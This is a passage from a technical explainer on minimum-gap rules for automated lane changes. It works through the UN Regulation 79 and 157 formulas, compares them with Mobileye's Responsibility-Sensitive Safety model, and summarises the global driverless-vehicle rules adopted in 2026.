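All 38 human drivers had avoided a crash, so the sample is biased in their favour. Still, an authority that relied on the late-braking model would class three collisions that real drivers avoided as unpreventable, and would excuse an automated car that crashed in the same way. If it relied on a very early-braking model instead, it would hold the automated car responsible for collisions that few humans could avoid.

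### Changing lane in front of an approaching vehicle

When the car itself changes lane, the legal question is how close the new follower may be. Regulation 79 calls a situation critical if the follower would have to brake harder than 3 m/s², starting 0.4 seconds after the lane change begins, to stay at least one second of the lane changer's travel behind it. The system must then cancel the lane change if it has not yet begun. If F is the follower's speed and L the lane changer's, the minimum lag gap is

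(F − L) × 0.4 + (F − L)² ÷ (2 × 3) + L × 1.

The first term is the distance the follower closes before it brakes, the second is the distance it closes while braking, and the third is the gap that must remain. With the follower at 130 km/h (36.1 m/s) and the car at 100 km/h (27.8 m/s), the terms are 3.3, 11.6 and 27.8 m, for a total of 42.7 m.

These figures come from the 2018 text. A supplement in force since January 2022 added a tolerance factor for critical situations, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2021).

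Regulation 157 uses the same calculation for automated lane changes, but allows a reaction delay of 0.4 seconds only if the car's sensors detected the follower's full width for at least one second while the car was already moving sideways. Otherwise the delay must be 1.4 seconds, which raises the minimum distance in this example to 51 m. The follower has about 1.4 seconds to react in either case, but in the first case one second of that time passes before the car crosses the line.

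Under the regulation, the car should also aim not to make the follower brake at all, especially in non-urgent lane changes such as overtaking. If the sensors detect no vehicle, the car must assume that one is approaching just beyond their range at up to 160 km/h. A car travelling at 100 km/h therefore needs a clear view of 81 m to the rear. Regulation 79 allows a rear sensor range of 55 m, but a car with that range generally can't change lanes below 85 km/h.

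Both regulations therefore contain a gap acceptance rule, with a critical gap that depends on the two speeds. MOBIL's safety criterion has the same structure, with a braking limit of about 4 m/s². In the motorway scene, the follower was travelling at 33 m/s and the lane changer at 25 m/s, with a lag gap of 40 m. The UN formula requires 39 m with the short reaction time and 47 m with the long one. Whether the lane change is legal therefore depends on how long the follower has been in view.

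### If the follower accelerates

The formula includes the follower's speed at the start but not its acceleration, so the assumption behind it fails if the follower speeds up. Regulation 157 requires the car to consider its own acceleration and braking, but not the follower's.

The one-second gap provides some protection if the follower accelerates instead of braking. Suppose the lane change starts with the follower exactly 42.7 m behind, travelling at 130 km/h to the lane changer's 100 km/h, and the follower accelerates at 1 m/s². After 2 seconds, it is 24 m away, and braking at 3 m/s² would still leave 6 m. After 3 seconds, it is 13 m away and must brake at 4.9 m/s² to avoid a collision. If it never brakes, it hits the lane changer after 4.1 seconds, compared with 5.1 seconds if it had held its speed.

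So the rule protects against a driver who is slow to cooperate, but not against one who deliberately accelerates to close the gap. The car has to detect that acceleration and respond. Regulation 157 lets the car abandon a lane change and steer back if traffic allows. It also forbids crossing the line unless the car predicts that the relevant part of the target lane will stay free throughout the manoeuvre, but it sets no accuracy requirement for that prediction.

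According to GlobalAutoRegs, Germany has proposed that Regulation 79's formula include the lane changer's acceleration and the follower's braking, either of which would permit smaller gaps. The same reasoning would require a larger gap when the follower is already accelerating.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed a stricter approach, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), in its 2017 paper *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. RSS expresses the legal duty of care as mathematical rules. Under these rules, a car must not hit the vehicle ahead, cut in recklessly or assume that others will respect its right of way. It must also take care where visibility is limited and avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another.

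For two vehicles in the same lane, the rear one travelling at speed F and the front one at speed L, the minimum safe distance is

Fρ + ½Aρ² + (F + Aρ)² ÷ (2b) − L² ÷ (2B),

or zero if the result is negative. The formula assumes that the rear driver accelerates at up to A during a response time ρ and then brakes at b or harder, while the front vehicle brakes at up to B.

RSS leaves these values open. According to *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020), they set a balance between safety and usefulness that can differ between societies. The next table uses the fuzzy model's reaction time of 0.75 seconds and its braking rates of 4 m/s² and 7 m/s², with an assumed acceleration of 2 m/s².

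| New follower | Lane changer | UN formula, short reaction | UN formula, long reaction | RSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 km/h | 100 km/h | 43 m | 51 m | 149 m |
| 33 m/s | 25 m/s | 39 m | 47 m | 129 m |
| 8 m/s | 8 m/s | 8 m | 8 m | 13 m |

Most of the difference at high speed comes from the assumption about the vehicle in front. RSS leaves enough room for the lane changer to make an emergency stop immediately after moving over. The UN formula assumes that the lane changer keeps going, and Regulation 157 supports this assumption by limiting how hard the car may brake during the lane change and for 2 seconds afterwards, except in an emergency.

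RSS also allows for a follower that accelerates, but only during the response time. In the table, the response time is 0.75 seconds, and the follower gains 1.5 m/s during it. If the follower keeps accelerating after that, RSS doesn't guarantee that the cars stay apart. Instead, RSS assigns responsibility for the crash to whoever failed to respond properly once the situation became dangerous, according to *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019).

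The fuzzy model calculates its safe distance using the RSS formula with zero acceleration, then adds 2 m. When a vehicle cuts in, an RSS car brakes as soon as the other vehicle violates both the sideways and lengthwise safety distances, while the fuzzy model allows for gentle braking, according to *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024). In the earlier example, with a car pulling out 100 m ahead of the automated car, RSS would require braking of at least 4 m/s² once the vehicles are also too close sideways, whereas the fuzzy model starts braking at 1.7 m/s².

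### Less prediction, fewer gaps

Like the worst-case merging rule tested in simulation, these limits make safety depend less on forecasting whether another driver will yield. A planner that keeps the minimum distance needs only the vehicles' speeds and positions, and the assumption that the following driver will brake moderately. If its forecast of yielding is wrong, the result is usually a delay.

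But the UN formula, like MOBIL's safety criterion, relies on a forecast of how the follower will respond. The formula assumes that the follower will react in about 1.4 seconds and brake at up to 3 m/s² if necessary.

The main objection to fixed limits is that they can block merging in dense traffic. Mobileye's paper argues against assuming the worst, because a car that considered every extreme action by others couldn't drive at all, and an overly defensive one would confuse people and hold up traffic. A strict enough limit causes the frozen robot problem, in which the car waits indefinitely for a gap.

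When traffic and the lane changer are both moving at 8 m/s, Regulation 157 requires 8 m behind the lane changer. In a typical 14 m gap, that leaves a 5 m long car with 1 m in front. If the follower makes room as the cooperative drivers in Nanjing did, the gap grows to 19.4 m and leaves 6.4 m in front. Both distances are shorter than the regulation's normal following distance of about 10 m at this speed, though it allows a temporary shortfall. With the RSS values in the table, only about 1 m would remain in front even after the follower had made room.

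Carmakers raised this objection to Regulation 79 in a February 2020 proposal, recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2020). They said the formula ignores how the vehicles' speeds change, so it requires gaps that don't usually occur in some traffic conditions. Their proposal would have let each manufacturer use its own formula, provided that the safety principle stayed the same. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN working party on automated vehicles had been divided over such changes for several sessions.

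Regulation 157 leaves some room for cooperation. The car may begin the lane change procedure, which starts with the indicator, when enough space is available or "expected to become available shortly", so it can signal and give the follower a chance to drop back. But the sideways approach to the line and the crossing should form one continuous movement, which makes it hard to inch up to the line and wait for a response, as some of the simulated planners do.

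### The rules adopted in 2026

A broader set of UN rules will cover fully driverless vehicles. The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted them on 24 June 2026, and they take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026).

The global rules for driverless vehicles consist of two parallel texts. One, UN Regulation No. 185, sets conditions for approving vehicles with automated driving systems, from cars to buses and lorries (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Under the procedure in a July notice from the United Nations (2026), it will bind the countries in the approval system except those that notify the UN that they disagree or won't apply it. The other is a Global Technical Regulation, which countries put into effect through their own law. A UN official told the Chinese news agency Xinhua that Canada, China, the European Union,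 Japan, the UK and the United States have endorsed it (*UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role*, 2026).

The central requirement is evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists the manufacturer's main duties under the Global Technical Regulation:

- run a safety management system
- test the vehicle in simulation, on a track and on real roads
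- present a safety case, a documented argument that the system can handle the whole driving task
- monitor the vehicles after their release and report on their performance.

The vehicle must also store data about its automated driving. Investigators could use this data to establish what the vehicle did before a collision with a car that failed to yield.

This approach leaves more to judgement than a formula for the lag gap does. A manufacturer could argue that its car merges safely into gaps shorter than Regulation 157 allows, but would have to support the claim with tests and road data. The amount of evidence needed will depend partly on a guidance document that was still a draft when the working party prepared for its September session, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).
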